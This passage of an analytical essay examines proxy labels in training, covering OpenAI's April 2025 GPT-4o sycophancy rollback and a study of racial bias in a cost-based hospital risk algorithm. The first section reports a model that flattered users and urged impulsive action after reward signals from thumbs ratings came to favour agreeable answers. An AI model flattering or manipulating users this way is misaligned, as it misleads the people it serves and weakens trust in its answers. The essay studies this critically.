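On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, the company realised something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI gave its account of the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

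The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

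A small shift in the weights given to two reward models can make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, and the model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 higher, so training encourages it. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't said what weights it used. An engineer who checked each change separately could find that none was enough to reverse the sign of the overall difference.

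Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of them measured flattery. OpenAI also ran a live test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the update. Such tests use measures including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The thumbs ratings had also become part of the training, so the live test was likely to miss the same problems as the training.

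Only the experts who tried the model by hand noticed a problem. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on a large amount of favourable user data over the vague doubts of a few people, and it now calls this the wrong decision. The experts were right in this case, but a company that delayed an update whenever a tester felt uneasy would delay many good ones. The experts would have been more persuasive if they had compared the new and old models on a set of personal questions and counted how often each one flattered the user.

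OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when live tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

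The case is weaker evidence against behavioural labels than it first appears, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account has no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal. Meta could isolate the effect of hearts because it trained versions that differed only in the weight on them. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment. In an earlier statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Both explanations could be true, but the earlier one would suggest a different remedy, such as waiting for longer-term feedback. Companies explain their training in this detail mostly after something has gone wrong, so reports of failures can't show how often training on thumbs fails.

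The case shows that a large company with experienced testers can release a model with a serious fault that its users' reactions didn't reveal. The fault became obvious within days because so many people used the model. A bias that affected only unusual medical questions could have lasted much longer.

### Health costs as a label for health need

Hospitals in the United States also use rankers to decide which patients should get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such commercial algorithm, which scores patients by the predicted cost of their care over the next year. Cost is a proxy label for how ill patients are. It resembles a behavioural label because it records what patients and doctors did, and insurers already have it for everyone they cover.

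The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital, together with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. They could therefore check the scores against both cost, which was the proxy, and measures of health. The scores were fair as predictions of cost. Among the top 5 per cent by score, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

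The reason is that the health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This gap appears only when equally ill patients are compared. Black patients cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were more often ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap, including transport, jobs that make it hard to see a doctor, distrust and discrimination.

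The algorithm learned the racial difference without using race as an input, because it accurately predicted costs that reflected that difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the damage by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which shows how far the original selection was from one based on illness alone. A hospital could not make the same swaps in practice, because it would need to know in advance how ill each patient would be.

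They also trained new models on different labels to test a remedy that a hospital could use. All the models used the same inputs, which again excluded race.

| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, as expected, but the two models were otherwise about equally accurate. The developers could not have seen from accuracy figures alone how much the choice of label mattered. According to the trade news site HealthExec, the researchers later retrained the algorithm on a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

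The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, because hospital records contain only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often will have fewer diagnoses. If this affects Black patients more, the new label still understates their needs, though by less than cost does.

The algorithm flagged everyone above the 55th percentile, and doctors then considered whether to enrol them, making the final decision for most patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. If doctors had taken the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. Expert review of a biased ranking may therefore correct little of the bias, especially if the experts don't know what kind of error to look for.

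Developers who have only the cost label can still reduce the error by choosing inputs carefully. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as age and race. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs very well, but they also carry the old difference in spending into the new predictions.

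They could check this only because the data included patients' later health. Where correct labels are too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise collecting them for a smaller group, which may be enough to choose the inputs even if it is too small to train a model. A small sample may also be enough to choose the label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test of a method called AEquity on 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available records, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The paper reports that this sample was enough to find the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses. The researchers already knew from Obermeyer and colleagues that total cost was a bad label for Black patients. Developers who don't know which group a label harms would need a sample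 with enough people from every group that might be affected.
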